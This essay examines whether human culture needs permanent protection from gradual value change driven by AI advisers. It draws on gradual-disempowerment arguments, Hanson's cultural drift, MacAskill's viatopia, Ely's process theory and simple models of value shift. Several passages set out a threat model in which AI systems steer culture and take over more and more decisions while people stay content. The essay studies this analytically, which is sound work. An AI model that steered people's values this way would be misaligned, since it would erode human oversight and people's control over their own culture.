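Sahoo's main claim is that this kind of loss makes itself hard to notice. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. Someone whose idea of a good life has changed will judge the new customs by that new idea and will probably approve of them. Kulveit agrees. He expects disempowerment to "probably feel fine", because people will have a culture that explains why it is moral progress. He adds that voting wouldn't help, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. Sahoo therefore wants rules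 in place before the change happens, including citizens' assemblies with binding powers and an index of human influence over culture.

Sydney is a poor illustration of this, although Sahoo calls it memetic capture on a very small scale. He defines capture as something that people fail to recognise, but the character appeared in *The New York Times* in February 2023, the same month he says users drew it out.

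If nobody could notice the loss, it's fair to ask what makes it a loss. Conflict with the values people held before isn't enough, because a great deal of moral progress would then count as damage. Kulveit and colleagues point out, for example, that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

Another standard is welfare. Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can study how a culture affects people's welfare even if it has shaped their preferences. This standard works for the Xhosa, because starvation was bad for them whatever they believed, but it works less well for people who are healthy, comfortable and content and have only lost their say in where their culture goes.

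A better standard is whether people could still change course if they wanted to. This extends to a whole society the test that Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applies to individuals. An outsider could apply it without asking whether people approve of their culture, by checking whether those who began to object could find an audience, start schools and win others over. But Sahoo admits that a community might freely choose to hand more of its culture to AI, and he sees no clean way to respect that choice while protecting the community's power to reverse it.

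A society's members don't all change at once, so some can still report the loss. Old people remember how things were, immigrants can compare, and libraries keep what earlier generations wrote. One of Sahoo's own cases supports this. He argues that AI systems trained mainly on English-language, Western text are pushing Indigenous cultures aside, and that Indigenous communities find these systems don't support their ways of passing on knowledge. They can tell because they still have their own traditions for comparison. So cultural displacement goes completely unnoticed only where hardly anyone with different values is left.

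The strong form of Sahoo's claim is also impossible to refute, because it would count people's contentment as a symptom of the problem. A weaker and more believable form is that people notice problems late, and that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that all is well. That is a good reason to monitor what AI does to a culture, but not to overrule people who say they are happy with theirs.

### Whether people would fight back

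Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that declines a long way with little resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds this implausible. He objects that their feedback loops, like those in a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, only make things worse, and that people appear in them as onlookers. He proposes looking instead for social mechanisms, the recurrent processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads.

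One such mechanism is interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, just as customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People also organise resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Psychologists have found that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom tend to try to regain it, which they call reactance. Because institutions in the United States, the European Union and China already regulate AI differently, Jedlička doubts that they would all follow the same path.

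He coins the term "social singularity" for the point when people's expectations of very powerful AI provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before such AI exists, and might even keep it from being built.

The criticism isn't entirely fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do list ways people deliberately guide their culture, such as education and public criticism. They also ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But they say little about organised revolt, and Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a serious problem for the cultural argument. If countries developed differently, people could compare their own culture with others, and the competition between groups that made the guardrail work would continue.

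David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, does expect a backlash. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), he predicts that voters will want to keep their jobs and that every politician will promise to protect those jobs. But he thinks competition will leave governments no workable way to slow automation. This is plausible for factories and armies but less convincing for culture, since a country could require AI advisers to give both sides of a question about ageing parents without losing a war or much trade.

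A better reply for culture is that people need a grievance and a target before they resist. The textile workers knew which machines threatened their living. In the imagined case there is no such target, and people who have come to feel less bound to their parents won't feel that anyone has taken a freedom from them, so reactance may never begin. A reader of Kulveit's essay hoped that trustworthy AI advisers would help people resist harmful ideas. When someone else suggested that wealth would protect people, Kulveit answered that culture helps set people's goals. The same answer applies to advisers, because an adviser that faithfully serves a person's goals will also serve the ones that person has absorbed from an AI-made culture.

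Jedlička concedes much of this. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that societies that have escaped technological traps before may not escape this one. A revolt would probably be about jobs or surveillance, and it could succeed on both without reversing the slower changes in people's values.

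## The view that culture should get no permanent protection

People who oppose any permanent protection for culture can accept that AI might slowly change a society's values and that no revolt would change them back. They doubt that a lasting rule would help. Some say there has never been an unsteered culture to protect, and others fear the power of whoever enforced the rule. Still others think human culture is already changing for the worse, so protecting the way it changes would preserve the damage. All of them could still support ordinary laws on AI, which later generations can repeal.

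### Culture has never been free of influence

Earlier technologies and institutions changed values too. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimates that cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He used each city's distance from Mainz, where printing began, to account for other reasons a city might have both had a press and become Protestant. Markets may also have affected morality. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, compared the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that trust and moral duties towards everyone feature more in the stories of groups that traded and used money. This evidence is mainly correlational.

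Brazilian soap operas come closest to the imagined case of the AI advisers. One network, Rede Globo, made nearly all of them. In 115 soaps it showed between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazilian women had about six children on average in 1960 and nearly three in 1991. Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) could compare births with and without it. Coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6%, roughly as much as two more years of education, and by 11% among women aged 35 to 44. Parents in covered areas were also more likely to name babies after that year's characters. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect.

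The military rulers who promoted Globo didn't plan this. They wanted to unify the country and populate its remote borders, and they had no policy of reducing births. Some of the writers wanted to spread new values, because they were in political trouble with the regime and saw soap operas as a way to fight it. But viewers knew they were watching fiction, and it would be hard to name one whom Globo had manipulated. So television steered a whole population without obviously wronging anyone, and an opponent of protection can ask why culture needs a permanent guarantee against AI advice when it didn't need one against television.

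In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think the two are alike. They reject the idea that large models are intelligent agents and compare them to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of people know and want into one number, losing most of the detail, and a large model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology*, add that users have the illusion of interacting with just a machine, when many people are behind it. On this account, AI advice about an ageing parent reworks what many people have written about theirs.

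The comparison holds only while people keep doing the writing. Farrell and colleagues point out that cultural technologies would be useless if individuals didn't invent new beliefs and values for them to pass on. Globo, for example, needed its dissident writers, who would lose their influence if AI systems wrote the soap operas. If applicants let models write their letters, later models would learn from letters that no applicant wrote. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will replace people in this way. Farrell and colleagues limit their claim to the models of early 2025 and accept that future systems might be more like agents. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little human direction, so the comparison with print is already weaker than it was.

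Even if AI is something new, a rule against steering would be hard to obey. Every adviser has to mention something first. An AI could shuffle the order at random, but it would still have to choose which considerations to include and how to word them. If it refused to answer, people would turn to their relatives, who often have a stake in the decision.

However, the lack of a neutral starting point is just as much a problem for individuals. Parents, schools and friends influence everyone, yet few people conclude from this that manipulation is harmless. Under Ammann's criterion, whether a value change is legitimate depends on how it happened, so there is no need to compare the result to an uninfluenced self.

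Measuring one influence also doesn't require a culture free of all the others. La Ferrara and colleagues compared parts of Brazil with and without Globo, and both had churches, schools and a military government. Doing the same for AI advisers that reach every region at once would be harder in practice, but the idea of a baseline makes sense. However, a baseline can't show whether a change was wrong. People who accept the 6% figure could still disagree about whether Brazil's smaller families were a liberation or a loss.

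### Who would guard the guarantee

Somebody would have to decide which cultural changes broke a societal guarantee, and would gain power over the culture by doing so. A Chinese school reform shows how much a government can do with such power. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks at different times. The Ministry of Education wanted schooling to give students "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students, some of whom had used the old books and some the new. The new books led students to trust officials more, see China as more democratic and be more sceptical of free markets.

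This worked even though students could find other views online and knew that the Party chose the content for political reasons. But the books did not make students favour environmental protection, and if anything moved them the other way. Students' political activity hardly changed, perhaps because they had few chances to be active. Students at one elite university may also differ from other young people.

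An office that protected culture would need its own idea of a correct direction for values, even though it might not write textbooks. If the guarantee were permanent, no later electorate could abolish the office. Its powers would also be valuable to politicians. La Ferrara and colleagues describe how José Sarney's government in Brazil gave many television and radio licences to companies associated with members of congress, who later voted to extend the government's term from four years to five. An office that licensed AI advisers could strike similar bargains.

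Free-speech law would be another obstacle, at least in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not try to create what it considers a better balance of opinion by interfering with a platform's selection of posts. A law that told AI companies to balance their moral advice would meet the same objection. *Machine Manipulation*, a law student's note on social media platforms, argues that an editor who leaves such choices to AI should get less protection than a human editor, because this use of AI harms the values that free speech serves. Even if courts agreed, that would affect only the company's right to speak, and the woman who asks about her father has her own interest in getting an answer that no official has adjusted.

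Without a guardian, a few people still have the power to shape a culture's values. Eight families or groups control Brazil's television concessions, and a handful of companies decide what habits the most popular AI advisers have. A guarantee for individuals also needs someone to enforce it and define manipulation. A judge applying that guarantee has to determine whether an adviser lied or exploited a weakness, which doesn't require a view about what citizens ought to believe. A hostile judge could still call a religion's sermons manipulative, but would at least have to point to something the preacher did. The fear of a guardian is therefore most convincing when the guardian would judge the values people end up with.

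### Communities that seal themselves off

A community that uses AI to stop its own culture from changing would be a difficult case for any guardian. In a scenario that worries some people in AI safety, humans keep control of AI, power stays widely spread and nobody needs to work. A pastor asks an AI system how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. The system replies that members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it. It recommends content filters, lessons to teach children to resist doubt, and software to monitor what the children see.

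Parents who want this today have to vet every book and website, and their children often struggle to find good work in the wider world. AI could remove both problems by writing thousands of enjoyable novels that suit the faith and teaching university-level mathematics without ever mentioning evolution. If medicine also ended ageing, the same elders could run the church for a thousand years. Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 might still be learning that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

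A societal guarantee would have to take a side here. It could protect each community's way of handling its own values, which would mean protecting the filters. Or it could protect the openness of the wider society, but then a guardian would have to intervene in the community to expose children to ideas their parents reject, and would in effect decide which religions could last. Either choice, if permanent, would shape culture for a very long time.

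But the congregation could seal itself off just as easily if culture had no protection, so the scenario is not an argument for leaving culture unprotected. An individual guarantee might help, because software that notices a girl's doubts and heads them off before she can pursue them impedes her ability to direct her own values, which Ammann's criterion forbids. It is much less clear how the guarantee should apply to adults who ask for the filters themselves. The scenario also assumes that the filters almost never fail and that hardly anyone leaves, though young people have always left strict communities.

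### Hanson's case that culture has gone wrong

The economist Robin Hanson hopes that competition among AI systems will restore strong cultural selection, and he thinks the world has too few insular groups. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that cultural evolution works only if there are many different cultures and bad ones fail quickly enough. Three hundred years ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change. War, famine and disease were so harsh that neighbours soon replaced any culture that changed for the worse. Since then, a few hundred national cultures have crushed the peasant ones, and a single worldwide elite culture now dominates the nations. Peace and wealth now keep nearly every culture alive, while people admire activists who push for big changes that have little to do with survival.

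Hanson calls the result "cultural drift", meaning a movement away from habits that help a culture last, which is narrower than any gradual movement of the average. Drift doesn't affect technology much, because one firm can try a new method on its own, and if the method fails, only that firm fails. Norms about marriage or children are harder to vary, since people who share a culture press one another to conform.

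His main evidence is falling birth rates. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stall, until small religious groups with large families take over. He says the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. At that rate, a group grows about a thousandfold in two centuries.

It isn't clear that the world has become a single culture. In *World Value Drift*, Hanson discusses an analysis of 40 World Values Survey questions asked more than once in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National values moved apart overall. Differences between countries over whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%, and those over the importance of obedience in children grew by 42%. When first asked, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. The latest figures are 18% for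 Australians and 49% for Pakistanis.

Hanson calls the divergence "mildly good news" but thinks variety is still far too low. He says elites around the world are probably closer to the rich Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. That may be right, but the survey sampled whole populations, so it can't confirm this. One of his readers asked what outcome he had in mind when he said variety was too low.

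The reader's question points to a weakness in the whole theory. Hanson thinks cultural drift is partly a return to the ways of our forager ancestors, and he lists more leisure, more democracy and less war among its likely effects, which most people would call progress. He answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. But this only gives people who value democracy a reason to help democratic societies last, not a reason to want less democracy.

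His proposal would also alarm anyone who fears a guardian. In *the end of culture*, he rejects social collapse and a fragmented world as terrible or infeasible, and recommends "deliberate steering". People would first learn to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. They would then need more competent governments, such as ones run for profit, and would have to value adaptation more. Markets could estimate a small group's future success, and its leaders would lose their jobs if the estimate fell. Another reader objected that a modern society can't easily decide who steers or which values count as adaptation. Whoever did decide would have more power over culture than a societal guarantee is likely to give anyone.

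AI could provide the selection without anyone directing it. Hanson suggests in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that AI workers would multiply until their wages fell to subsistence, and that their cultures would then face pressures as harsh as those on our ancestors. He worries that people will prevent this by tying AI to human culture, and considers that a neglected downside of AI safety. If nobody prevented it, the result could resemble an economy Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people stay rich while AI systems make more and more of the decisions, until almost all activity serves AI operations.

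Hanson makes a better point about permanence in *AI is Acceleration*. He argues that descendants have always changed their ancestors' values, and that stopping them would take unprecedented powers over them. A guarantee that permanently fixed the direction of culture would be a power of that kind.

Hanson's diagnosis also supports the case for protecting cultural variety. If cultures are already too similar, AI advisers that give hundreds of millions of people the same four options will make the problem worse, and a rule that kept the advisers different would help a little. Hanson would say that variety is useful only if worse cultures then lose out, but selection can't work on ways of life that no longer exist, so he too has a reason to want variety preserved.

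### AI as an aid to moral reasoning

Cultural change has also gone wrong morally, and AI might help it go better. People take most of their beliefs on trust from those around them, which helps them learn useful customs quickly but also lets them pick up cruel ones. Many societies defended slavery for centuries. An AI adviser could point out that someone applies one standard to relatives and another to strangers, or describe how a decision looks to someone who isn't present. Farrell and colleagues suggest letting models with different perspectives debate one another, which might produce hybrid views or reveal patterns that no individual could see. They have mainly science and complex problems in mind, but such debates could also help with moral questions.

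Checking the results would be harder in ethics. An experiment can show that an AI system's chemistry is wrong, but people judge its moral suggestions by the values they already have, which may have come from AI. Some people also wouldn't want the help. If an AI system told the pastor's congregation that the evidence was against their faith, many would probably switch to a system that disagreed.

Another difficulty, as Farrell and colleagues explain, is that models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. Many moral reforms began as rare opinions. A model trained on the writings of 1700 would have had far more material defending slavery than opposing it, and if everyone had asked that model for advice, the early abolitionists might have found it harder to be heard.

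These are reasons to want several different AI advisers and to keep human critics involved, but not to keep AI out of moral debate. A rule that kept a society's values on the course they would have taken without AI would block AI's good arguments as well as its bad influence.

### What kind of protection is left

Opponents of permanent protection have a strong case against any guarantee that fixes the direction of a society's values, even if those values would have taken the same direction without AI. Nobody can show that the direction is right, and enforcing it would require a lasting authority over what people believe. The opponents' case is weaker against rules about how AI may influence people, or against a guarantee that covers only the conditions under which people change their values.

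They can also point out that societies have managed earlier technologies without permanent rules. Print led to libel laws and peer review, and markets led to deposit insurance and financial regulators. Farrell and colleagues note that these institutions took sustained effort, worked with varying success and needed continual revision, which a permanent rule would make difficult. But revision depends on people who still see a problem and have the power to act on it. If AI helped one set of values become permanently dominant, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think possible, ordinary law would offer little protection, because the people in charge of revising it would hold those values too.

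## The view that only the conditions for changing values should be guaranteed

Ordinary law can protect a culture only while people are still able to revise it. Supporters of a fourth position would therefore permanently guarantee that people can object to prevailing opinion, live in different ways, leave a community they no longer believe in, and undo what an earlier generation decided. They would leave everything else open, including which values a society holds and how fast those values change. The society in the imagined case could come to feel more or less bound to ageing parents, as long as people who disliked the change kept a real chance of reversing it.

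### What moral change has needed

Mill, in *On Liberty*, wanted people to be free to try different "experiments of living", provided they harmed nobody else, so that practice could show what each was worth. Following the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, he named two requirements, freedom and variety of situations, and thought England was losing the second. People increasingly read the same things, went to the same places and had the same hopes. Mill saw that such a society could still change. He wrote that the rule of custom in modern Europe "does not preclude change, provided all change together", and the imagined case is a change of this kind.

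People who approve of a new norm will call it moral progress, so their approval is weak evidence that it is. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses Mill's idea to propose judging the norm by how society came to adopt it. If a society reached the norm by correcting its biases, or by trying new arrangements and living with the results, that is a reason to trust it.

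Powerful people's bias is especially hard to correct because they can impose a rule on others and then assume that everyone accepts it. In the Examining Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson gives the example of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who thought women should have equal rights at once but proposed to free slaves over several decades, partly to spare their owners from ruin. Anderson doubts that argument alone can correct such a bias. She thinks it also takes "contention", in which people at the bottom complain, refuse to cooperate and disrupt normal life.

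The campaign against the British slave trade started with a small minority. In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, set up the London committee that led it. Five years later, about 390,000 people signed petitions to Parliament, and many families gave up slave-grown sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

Slaveholders in the American South claimed that slaves lived better than wage workers in the North. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) answers that enslaved people's own actions were evidence against this, since they kept escaping north while no stream of free workers came south to become slaves. After emancipation, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to work out what free labour meant, and freed people fought over the terms. Anderson concludes that they won more freedom than the arguments of many white abolitionists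 would have given them.

So abolition needed people with unpopular opinions who could organise as well as speak freely, and places to escape to where the rules were already different. But these conditions can't be strictly necessary, because enslaved people resisted even though the law denied them nearly all of them.

Abolition may also have depended on luck. The historian Christopher Brown, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but there was no lasting, successful campaign against it before Britain's. If abolition had been inevitable, several such movements should have arisen independently. New moral movements may therefore be fragile, and a modest early handicap, such as chatbots' bias towards existing policy, could matter a great deal. Open conditions also help bad movements. Social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive,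 according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises Anderson's work.

### Courts that guard the process

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely developed a constitutional version of this position. Ely (1978) argued in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* that judges should leave decisions about which values matter most to the political process. Judges should make sure that everyone can take part in that process and that majorities don't shut minorities out of its benefits. He expanded the argument in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*.

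Ely started from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), a Supreme Court case about adulterated milk. The footnote suggested that courts might look harder at laws that restrict the political processes people normally use to repeal bad laws, and at laws aimed at minorities that prejudice keeps from defending themselves politically. Ely thought the Supreme Court had followed this approach under Chief Justice Earl Warren in the 1950s and 1960s. For example, it struck down voting districts of very unequal size and made states list minor parties on the ballot.

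He also argued from history that the United States Constitution mostly sets out who decides what, and that its few attempts to freeze a value have gone badly. The original text stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808 and required states to return people who had escaped slavery. An amendment banned alcohol in 1919, and another repealed the ban in 1933.

A judge who applied Ely's theory to culture would ask whether people who believe children have a strong duty to their parents can publish, start schools, choose or build AI advisers that reflect their outlook, and reach those who disagree. The judge would take no position on what children owe their parents.

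Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, report that most scholars have long regarded Ely's distinction between process and values as a failure. Ely wanted judges to strike down laws that express hostility to a minority. But a law can single out a religious minority or sexual harassers, and calling only the first prejudice is a moral judgement. They quote the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman: "One person's 'prejudice' is, notoriously, another's 'principle.'"

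Doerfler and Moyn's own criticism is that Ely trusted judges to protect the rules of elections. Ely thought politicians were the last people to trust with those rules, whereas judges with lifetime posts had no stake in who won. Doerfler and Moyn reply that judges still have political allies, and that American judges have let parties draw district boundaries to suit themselves. Doerfler and Moyn would leave the job to legislatures.

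The evidence is mixed. After the 2020 presidential election, dozens of judges from across the political spectrum rejected Donald Trump's attempts to overturn the result. But judges may be better at stopping an open attempt to ignore a count than at correcting rules that gradually come to favor one side. That would be discouraging here, since a bias in AI advice would probably be gradual.

### A clause that no majority can amend

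Entrenchment means placing a rule beyond ordinary repeal, and Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains an extreme form of it. Two-thirds of each house of parliament can amend most of the document, but Article 79(3), which lawyers call the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' share in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people and the law binds the government.

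The drafters of Germany's postwar constitution remembered March 1933, when parliament passed the Enabling Act by a two-thirds majority and let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Their clause protects democracy against a majority that wants to abolish it, and leaves most policy to elections. It is less purely procedural than Ely's theory, because it also protects dignity, which is a value, and federalism, which is only one way to organise a democracy.

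Some critics object that the clause binds people who weren't yet born when it was written. Germans also never approved the Basic Law in a referendum. Others think the clause gives judges too much power. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court used it to limit how much authority Germany could hand to the European Union, and listed fields, such as criminal law, public spending and schooling, in which the country must keep enough room to decide for itself. Many lawyers pointed out that the Basic Law contains no such list.

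The opposite complaint is that the clause does too little. The court has never struck down a constitutional amendment under it. In 1970 a majority upheld an amendment that let the state carry out secret surveillance and bar the people affected from challenging it in court. Three judges dissented, arguing that the amendment violated the clause.

Article 146 also lets Germans replace the Basic Law, which lapses on the day a new constitution they have freely adopted takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether the eternity clause would bind the people who wrote that constitution. If it wouldn't, the clause stops a passing majority from dismantling democracy but lets the nation adopt a new constitution without that limit. A guarantee for culture could copy this design, but somebody would then have to judge whether AI had left the people free enough to choose.

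### Locking something in to keep the future open

To stop a society from permanently locking in its values, people may have to lock in certain institutions and ideas, such as free debate. MacAskill discusses this "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). It resembles the older question of whether a tolerant society should tolerate those who would end tolerance.

Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill writes that if lock-in will happen either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". The post complains that he pays little attention to conscience. This matters for a guarantee that covers only the conditions for changing values, because many dissenters aren't exploring. Quakers who opposed slavery were sure that it was wrong, and a society built for open-minded exploration would still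 need room for people who have made up their minds.

In *what sort of post superintelligence society should we aim* (2026), he calls his more recent version of the goal "viatopia", a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares it to the position of a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. Utopians try to design the ideal society, and their descendants have usually been appalled by the designs. Protopianism, his term for the opposite approach, means fixing urgent problems one at a time. He thinks it gives too little guidance on choices such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom.

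MacAskill's provisional list for viatopia begins with things that would help a society whatever it wanted, including wealth, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions for steering well. Many different futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and public debate should let better arguments win over time. These structures should also be hard to overturn, which brings back the paradox, because any mistakes in them would be hard to correct.

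In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill compares his aim to the US Constitutional Convention, which settled how Americans would make decisions and left them free to experiment. But the convention also protected the slave trade for twenty years. People who intend to set only a procedure can still write protections for a particular interest into it, especially when those who would object are absent.

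### Groups that learn apart

A reader of the viatopia essay suggested keeping several types of civilisation going and letting those that served people's welfare spread. Zhong and colleagues model a similar process among groups that use AI differently. Some people use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, while others use it as a substitute and let it produce nearly everything.

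In each generation of the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. If that person's skill is *z*, a learner's skill is drawn from a roughly bell-shaped distribution with a long upper tail that peaks at *z* − α, where α is the usual learning error and β is the spread of the results. AI reduces both. In one comparison, complementary use cut the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution cut each by half.

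An example with invented starting numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose the best person scores 100, α is 7 and β is 1. For this type of curve, the average learner scores *z* − α + 0.58β, and the best of *N* learners can be expected to score *z* − α + β(0.58 + ln *N*). With 1,000 learners, the results are:

| How everyone uses AI | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 93.6 | 100.5 |
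| As a complement | 94.9 | 101.5 |
| As a substitute | 96.8 | 100.2 |

Using AI as a substitute is best for the average learner, but it produces the smallest advance among top learners, and the next generation learns from them. In the simulations, populations that used AI as a substitute led at first, but those that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations.

People in the model also tend to copy the AI habits of anyone more skilled. When everyone mixes freely, this copying makes substitution take over, although substitution slows everyone's progress. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. One began without AI, and two began with a few early users of one kind or the other. In one run, 85% of encounters were restricted to a person's own group, and complementary use eventually spread through all three groups. Over repeated runs with other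 settings, the figure had to be above roughly 90% for this to happen. Because unrestricted encounters can be with anyone, a figure of 90% with three equal groups means that about one encounter in fifteen is with an outsider.

To get this benefit, groups would have to preserve a wide spread of results among their members and real differences in how they use AI. They would need to be separate enough to keep out a habit with quick benefits until the slower benefits of another habit appear, but connected enough for others to copy what worked. Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping boundaries between organisations and training AI systems on more varied data.

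The model is about skill, which has a single score that everyone wants to raise, but two societies that disagree about how to treat ageing parents have no such score to compare. Hanson, who thinks cultures have drifted away from habits that help them last, would probably use survival as the score, but few people judge their values that way. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single AI system and that the theory behind it lacks strong empirical support.

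Values do face the same risk that something attractive to each person uses up variety that everyone needs. But the remedy fits poorly with the procedural position, because boundaries that keep more than nine-tenths of encounters inside a group would make it hard for dissenters to find allies outside or to learn that another life was possible. Slaves who escaped north, for example, depended on being able to cross a border.

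### Whether the conditions are neutral

Supporters hope that people with very different values could all accept this position. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people should not lock in today's Western values, because if the Nazis had won the war, their heirs would now be congratulating themselves on moral progress. But liberals value dissent, reflection and the freedom to leave more than many other people do, so a community that regards obedience as a virtue could fairly object that the guarantee favors liberal values.

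Mill's chapter gives grounds for suspicion of this view. He wrote that custom ruled "the whole East", and that if the Chinese were ever to improve further, foreigners would have to improve them. His argument for free experiment became a reason to interfere with people who hadn't asked for help.

One answer is to apply the conditions to society as a whole. Strict communities could then live as they liked, provided that members could leave and other ways of life existed outside. This works reasonably well for adults, but the children of the pastor's congregation can't choose to leave for a world they have never heard of. If they do hear of it, so many may leave that the congregation dies out.

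Another answer is to admit that the conditions rest on the moral premise that everyone who lives under a rule should have a say in whether it is acceptable. Anderson's method needs this premise, and a slaveholder would have rejected it. The premise also explains why a guarantee of reversibility would not allow a majority to bring back slavery. Enslaved people can't dissent safely or leave, so enslaving them would break the guarantee however many people voted for it.

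Some of the conditions are also less neutral than others. There is a good argument for guaranteeing exit, because an open society leaves room for people who want a life of obedience, while a sealed society leaves none for people who want an open life. The argument for guaranteeing reflection is weaker. MacAskill would like AI systems to have mild "prosocial drives" and to help people think about their values. An adviser that asked the woman in the imagined case to consider her father's feelings would encourage reflection, but it would also steer her, and across millions of conversations it could shift a country's values. It would be better for a permanent guarantee to protect people's freedom to reflect without creating a duty to promote reflection.

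Nobody can write the conditions for changing values in wholly neutral terms. But these conditions favour far fewer ways of life than a rule about which direction values should take, and people who dislike the conditions could still argue against them.

### Permanent or renewed each generation

Thomas Jefferson thought no generation had the right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it but can't dictate what happens to it after they die. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time. Madison replied that a government with an expiry date would invite dangerous struggles as the date approached and might leave a gap with no government. He added that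 the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit.

Jefferson's calculation depends on people dying. If medicine ended ageing, no new majority would replace the old one, and people would need some other reason to reopen old decisions.

AI strengthens the case for permanence, since a generation whose values it had already steered might see no reason to renew the rule.

On the other side, people will understand AI better in twenty years than they do now, and a badly written protection could hold values back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe one way this could happen. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of the person's values and pulls the person towards it. Because the estimate is partly out of date, the pull is towards the past. Suppose the values that suit people's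 circumstances move at a steady speed *v*. A person's own values then trail behind by

*v*(α + λ) / (λ*w*),

where α now stands for the strength of the assistant's pull, λ for how fast it updates its estimate, and *w* for how fast the person learns from circumstances. With the paper's default settings (0.1, 0.1 and 0.05), the gap is 40*v*, twice what it would be if the assistant had no pull. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the gap would shrink to 24*v*.

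The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues assume that some set of values is best for each set of circumstances, and that the assistant always pulls values backwards. A supporter of the procedural position would not build the first assumption into a guarantee. But the model does show a danger in a safeguard that seems obvious. A permanent rule that every assistant stay faithful to its user's existing values would prevent some manipulation, but it could also slow moral change across a whole society.

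The two approaches can be combined. A short permanent core could protect the rights to dissent, to leave and to reopen past decisions. Each generation could renew or rewrite the details, such as which AI systems the rules cover and how much those systems must differ from one another. If people failed to agree, the protection would lapse under Jefferson's plan. New York's constitution instead requires a vote every twenty years on whether to hold a convention to revise it, and it stays in force if voters say no, as they did in 1977, 1997 and 2017. Under a rule like New York's, a generation that had lost interest in the protection would still keep it, and its children would get another chance to decide.

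## How small influences on many people add up

The case for protecting a society as a whole assumes that AI could steer it without manipulating anyone. Models can show whether this is possible and what it would take, but not whether it is happening. AI might shift everyone's opinion slightly in the same direction, make people's mistakes more alike, replace many sources of ideas with a few, or repeat people's opinions back to them until they become overconfident. Each of these depends on assumptions that may not hold.

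### A small shift in everyone

Suppose a country is considering a law requiring grown children to pay towards their parents' care. People's sense of duty to their parents follows a bell curve, and everyone above the midpoint supports the law, so the country splits evenly. AI advice then lowers everyone's sense of duty by 0.05 standard deviations. If the standard deviation, which measures how spread out opinions are, is 2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, each person has moved by a tenth of a point.

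Support for the law falls from 50% to about 48%, which means one person in fifty has changed sides. In a country with 50 million adults, that is a million people, enough that it could decide a close vote. The share of people with unusual views changes by a larger proportion. Those who feel hardly any duty, at least two standard deviations below the original average, go from 2.3% of the population to 2.6%, an increase of about an eighth. These figures would be the same whether the advice was honest or deceptive.

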